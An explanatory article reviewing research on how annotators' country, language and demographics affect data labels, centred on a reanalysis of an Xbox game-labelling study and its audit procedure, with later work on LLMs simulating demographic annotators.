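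Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, reports a much better test. Collaborators in 24 countries gave questionnaires to 3,419 university students, randomly assigning half to English and half to their native language. Differences between countries were smaller in English for 64 of the 68 questions, and significantly smaller for 58.

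This is strong evidence that the language of a survey can change how much countries appear to differ, but it does not show that the translations were bad. Harzing's collaborators translated the questionnaire and then translated it back, as Pang's team did, and revised it where problems appeared. Harzing's preferred explanation is "cultural accommodation", in which people unconsciously adjust their answers to the culture they associate with a language. On this view, a Brazilian could give a more American answer in English even if the Portuguese label were perfectly translated, so culture and language are not fully separate explanations.

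Harzing later found that people chose the middle of a scale more often, and the extremes less often, when a questionnaire was in English rather than their native language. This could affect how often players chose "high replayability", the top step of its scale, in countries such as South Africa, where many answered in a language that was not their first.

### Disagreement within a single language

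Annotators in countries that share a survey language, such as Mexico and Argentina, still disagree about "high replayability", so translation into different languages can't be the whole cause. However, the same Spanish phrase may mean slightly different things in Mexico City and Buenos Aires.

Research on offensive language has used the same wording across countries more systematically. For CREHate, a 2024 dataset of English posts, five annotators in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether each post was hate speech. This removes translation from the comparison. But with five people per country, one person can reverse a three-to-two majority, so some of the disagreement between countries will be due to chance.

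Davani et al. went further in 2024 by measuring the annotators' values. They asked people from eight cultural regions to judge how offensive social media posts were and to complete a questionnaire about moral concerns, such as how much they care about fairness or loyalty. Judgements differed between regions even after the researchers accounted for gender, age and socioeconomic status, and whether or not participants had received a definition of offensiveness. Differences in moral concerns statistically explained a significant part of the gap between regions.

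This is a better way to study culture than giving every Korean the same score for long-term orientation, because it can show whether people in the same country who hold different values also label things differently. It still does not prove that moral concerns cause the judgements. Offensiveness is also much more obviously a moral matter than whether a game is cozy. Pang's team did not ask players about their values, so they could not run the same test on their own labels.

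## Training on annotators from many countries, and what it means for data annotation

A company with annotators in only one country needs to know how much worse its predictions will be elsewhere, whatever the reason countries disagree about a label. Pang and colleagues tested this by training one model on American answers and another on answers from other countries. The second model did better on the measure they emphasize and slightly worse on plain accuracy.

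### The experiment

The team set aside 30% of the survey answers for testing. From the rest, they built a "homogeneous" training set of American answers and a "heterogeneous" one of answers from the other 13 countries in the main analyses. They trained a logistic regression on each set to predict whether a player would apply a label, given the game, the label and the player's demographics.

| Game-label pairs | Training answers | F1 on test answers | Accuracy on test answers |
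|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | American | 0.848 | 0.758 |
| Consistent | Other countries | 0.852 | 0.759 |
| Inconsistent | American | 0.528 | 0.617 |
| Inconsistent | Other countries | 0.605 | 0.602 |

The choice of annotators for the training data hardly matters for pairs that countries label alike. For pairs they label inconsistently, training on the international answers raised F1 by 0.077 but lowered accuracy by 0.015.

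The paper describes a 7.7% improvement in F1 "across the entire test set", but that figure matches the gain in percentage points on the inconsistent game-label pairs alone. The relative gain on those pairs is 14.6%. Across the whole test set, the gain is probably less than two points, because four in five pairs are consistent and F1 for those rose by only 0.4 points.

### How F1 can rise while accuracy falls

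Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. F1 concentrates on one class of answer, such as "the label applies", and gives no credit for correct predictions of the other class:

precision = correct predictions of the class / all predictions of the class

recall = correct predictions of the class / all true members of the class

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 items, and 50 of them belong to the class that F1 counts.

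| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the counted class | 21 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct in the other class | 41 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.525 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 60% |

Model B finds nine more members of the counted class and gets eleven more of the other items wrong, so its F1 is higher and its accuracy is lower. A useless model that put all 100 items in the counted class would have an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than either model's.

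These invented numbers are very close to the real ones. F1 and accuracy together determine what share of all answers are correct predictions of the counted class:

share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / [2 × (1 − F1)]

For the inconsistent pairs, this gives 21% for the model trained on Americans and 30% for the international model. Subtracting these shares from the accuracy leaves 40% and 30% for correct predictions of the other class. F1 for that other class would have been about 0.68 for the model trained on Americans and 0.60 for the international model. Each model's two F1 scores average about 0.60. If the team calculated accuracy and F1 on the same pooled answers, as this assumes, the improvement depends entirely on which class they counted.

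The paper does not state which class its F1 scores count as positive. By the same formula, at least 67% of the answers on the consistent pairs must belong to that class. But the team's regression on cultural scores implies that players applied labels only about a third of the time, so the F1 scores probably measure how well the models predict that a player will *not* apply a label. If so, the international model predicted "no" about 20 percentage points more often than the American one on the inconsistent pairs, and was better at predicting "no" but worse at predicting "yes".

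This would also explain why Pang and colleagues found that F1 improved in every country, including the United States, even though the international model was trained without American answers. If the benefit came from learning how each country understands a label, F1 should have improved least in the United States. But a model that predicts "no" more often can easily score better on "no" in every country.

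Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here. The main experiment split the survey at random, so more than half of the test answers came from Americans, and the American model should predict those best. Accuracy for each country would have been more useful, but the team charted only F1 by country.

### Diverse answers or knowledge of the country

The international model was also the only one with a variable for the player's country, which would have been useless in a training set where everyone was American. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of diverse answers from the benefit of knowing where a player lives.

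The team illustrates this with the action game discussed earlier. The American model, which could tell Koreans and Nigerians apart only by age and gender, predicted that 55.47% of Koreans and 55.98% of Nigerians would choose "high replayability". The international model predicted 38.85% for Korea and 51.95% for Nigeria, much closer to the study's country estimates. But those estimates come from the same survey and also use the player's country, so some agreement was almost guaranteed.

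A third model, trained on the international answers without the country variable, would have helped to separate the two effects. The closest test in the paper used players from India and Saudi Arabia, whose answers were in neither training set. The international model could not have learned anything specific about these countries, yet its F1 was 2–3% higher than the American model's. This is better evidence for diverse annotators than the headline result, although the gain is smaller and the two countries together supplied only 270 entries. The gain could also come from the same shift towards "no".

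The researchers also repeated the main experiment with samples that matched the Xbox population, and with oversampling, which repeats some answers to make both training sets the same size. F1 still improved, so the amount of data probably does not explain the result. These checks do not show which class F1 should be calculated for.

The team's code is public, but Microsoft owns the survey data and has not released it. Outside researchers can apply the method to a new survey, but they can't rerun the original comparison with a third model or a different measure. Apparently no one has published a replication.

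### Six questions for an audit

Pang and colleagues turn their analyses into a question-based procedure that a company can follow before relying on a set of labels. Three of the questions concern countries and three concern languages.

| Question | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Do annotators in different countries agree about a label? | If not, consider correcting its scores for some countries. |
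| Do annotators within each country agree with one another? | If agreement is lower in one country, check whether the idea is unclear there or the translation is poor. |
| Can research on the cultures explain the disagreement? | Read earlier studies and consult experts on those cultures. |
| Do English-speaking countries agree? | If so, assume that the English label has a shared meaning. If not, return to the questions about countries. |
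| Do other countries agree with one another and with the English answers? | If not, investigate the translations. |
| Do bilingual people in one country answer alike in both languages? | If not, consult translators, then translate and back-translate again. |

The procedure works reasonably well on "high replayability". The four countries surveyed in English split evenly, so a company following the audit would look for differences between countries before paying for new translations.

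Other steps need more care. For a yes-or-no label, comparing the variance within each country adds nothing, because the variance is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no, and the company has already compared those shares. To answer the last question, the company would have to assign bilingual people to a language at random, which the Xbox study did not do. The team also advises that the translation is probably fine if the difference between languages is not significant. That is unsafe with groups as small as the study's own, in which even a 22-point gap was not significant.

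Pang and coauthors call the procedure "a guide rather than an oracle" and warn that labels can pass every test and still mean different things to different people. They also suggest using past data to check whether labels from diverse annotators improve a model's performance overall and within each group. Any company that plans to change its recommendations should run this check, because agreement about labels does not show whether players get better suggestions.

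### Correcting a label for each country

In the paper's example of a correction, a model estimates that 70% of American players but only 50% of Japanese players would call a game an action game, and the game's labels otherwise come in the same order in both countries. The company should then consider recommending the game as an action game less often to Japanese players.

Suppose a rival game scores 60% in both countries. The original game ranks above its rival in Japan if we use American scores for everyone, but below it if we use Japanese scores.

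This makes sense only if the 20-point gap is specific to the game. If Japanese players are less willing to tick "action" for any game, the rival should score lower in Japan too. Shifting the rival's score by the same amount in log-odds lowers it from 60% to about 39%, so the original game stays ahead. A company that corrected only one of the games would create a difference in rankings that doesn't exist among the players. It should first compare the same label across many games.

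The fairness case for corrections is still strong. Without them, annotators from the majority country decide what a label means for everyone, and players in smaller markets get most of the misleading descriptions. In the replayability example, a worldwide "yes" contradicts about 61% of Korean players, and a separate "no" for Korea reduces that to about 39%.

But 39% is a lot of people, and the correction treats them the way the American majority had treated Korea as a whole. Pang and colleagues recognize part of this problem, writing that using countries to represent cultures may entrench the values of whoever holds power. A country-level correction also misses immigrants, regional minorities and anyone else whose use of a label differs from the national majority's.

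A company usually has the least data about the countries that may need corrections most, so partial pooling would pull a correction for Nigeria most of the way to the average of other countries. Dropping small groups doesn't solve this, because it excludes minorities. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities by removing categories with few people. The Xbox team did something similar.

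A company can avoid some of the harm by keeping the percentage instead of converting it to a yes or no. With a Korean score of 39%, the game would rank lower but wouldn't be labeled as not replayable. The company could also let a person's own choices outweigh the country's score.

Newer methods try to represent disagreement within groups as well as between them. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) criticizes systems that predict one set of opinions for a whole country, and combines several viewpoints within each demographic group. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) models both kinds of disagreement about toxic language. Its system needs only each annotator's group, which is less intrusive than keeping a record of each person.

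### Whether demographics predict an annotator's answers

All these corrections assume that a person's group helps predict how that person will label an item. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which people had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. The collection has 147,297 judgements from 2,614 annotators, along with each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

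The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each annotator's answers. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics, identification number or both. When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, demographics improved the predictions. The identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference.

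Adding demographics to the text barely improved the model's predictions for annotators it had not seen in training. The earlier gains had come mainly from annotators with unusual combinations of traits, which let the model identify them individually and learn their labeling habits. It had learned little about how demographic groups label.

This is a serious reason for caution in predicting a stranger's labels from a demographic profile. It does not refute the Xbox study, because country was not among the four traits, and differences between countries may be larger than differences between age groups. But it suggests that a few labels from a particular Korean player could be more useful than knowing that the player is Korean.

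Results from 2026 are more favourable to using demographics to predict disagreement. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built DiADEM, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait. Training also penalises the network for misjudging how much annotators will disagree about an item. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with actual disagreement. The network gave race and age the most weight, both on DICES and on a dataset about political offence.

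The two results conflict less than they seem to. DiADEM's correlation measures how much people disagree about an item, while Orlikowski and colleagues scored predictions of individual answers. Their safety data also came from DICES, in a version with only 104 raters. In a group that small, a combination of race, age, gender and education can come close to identifying someone. The crucial test for a system like DiADEM is therefore how well it predicts the answers of people who were not in its training data.

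*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), a study of hate speech, finds that demographics are more useful when there are many training examples, when the same groups appear in training and testing, and when the text is ambiguous. The last finding fits the Xbox result, where the choice of training data mattered much more for disputed labels.

### When machines supply the labels

The advice to recruit annotators from more countries also assumes that people still do the labelling. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They describe a shift towards using people to check labels a model has already produced. People tend to accept a suggestion they have just seen, so their answers can move towards the model's.

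If Korean and American annotators both start from the same machine-made label, their answers may agree closely even if they would have disagreed without it. The Xbox audit would then wrongly count the label as consistent. A company that gives annotators machine-made labels should ask some annotators in each country to work without them, and run the audit on those answers.

Research on annotation is also narrow geographically. Of the 346 papers, 252 (72.8%) focused on the Global North, meaning mainly rich Western countries, 35 (10.1%) on the Global South, and 33 on both. These figures describe what the papers studied, not where their annotators lived, and the review covered only leading English-language conferences. Still, they suggest that advice about annotators in Nigeria or Colombia is based on much less research than advice about Americans.

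Some developers skip human annotators altogether and ask a language model to answer as a member of a particular group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether this works with 23 openly available models. They used three of the tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled: intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to five possible ratings with the ratings from a demographic group:

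similarity = 1 − (distance between the two sets of ratings) / 4

The distance measures how much probability would have to move along the scale, and by how many steps, to make the two sets match. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match.

When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models' predictions best matched the answers of White, college-educated annotators. Adding a demographic profile often made predictions less accurate for the people it was supposed to represent. It tended to move predictions towards the answers majority groups actually gave and away from those of minority groups, most strongly when the task was rating offensiveness. Profiles with two traits, such as race and gender, made the problem worse on that task.

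For example, when the prompt described the annotator as a woman, Llama 70B gave a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all" for an angry comment about abortion laws. Of the four women who rated it, two chose that answer, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Four people are too few to represent women in general, but the model put most of its probability on one answer even though these women disagreed.

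The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. But larger models within that range had the same problem. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which the labels from two proprietary models also differed most from those of Black annotators. They suspect instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, because profiles had an uneven effect only in models that had received it.

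They did not test nationality. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) describes a case in which nationality helped a model, which correctly inferred that a Canadian annotator might be more sensitive to a post attacking Canadians. The same method also produced stereotypes, such as the assumption that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence. A model has even less to reason from when judging whether a game is replayable, since being Korean does not obviously imply an answer. A company that replaced Korean annotators with a model imitating them would need real Korean answers to check whether the imitation was accurate.
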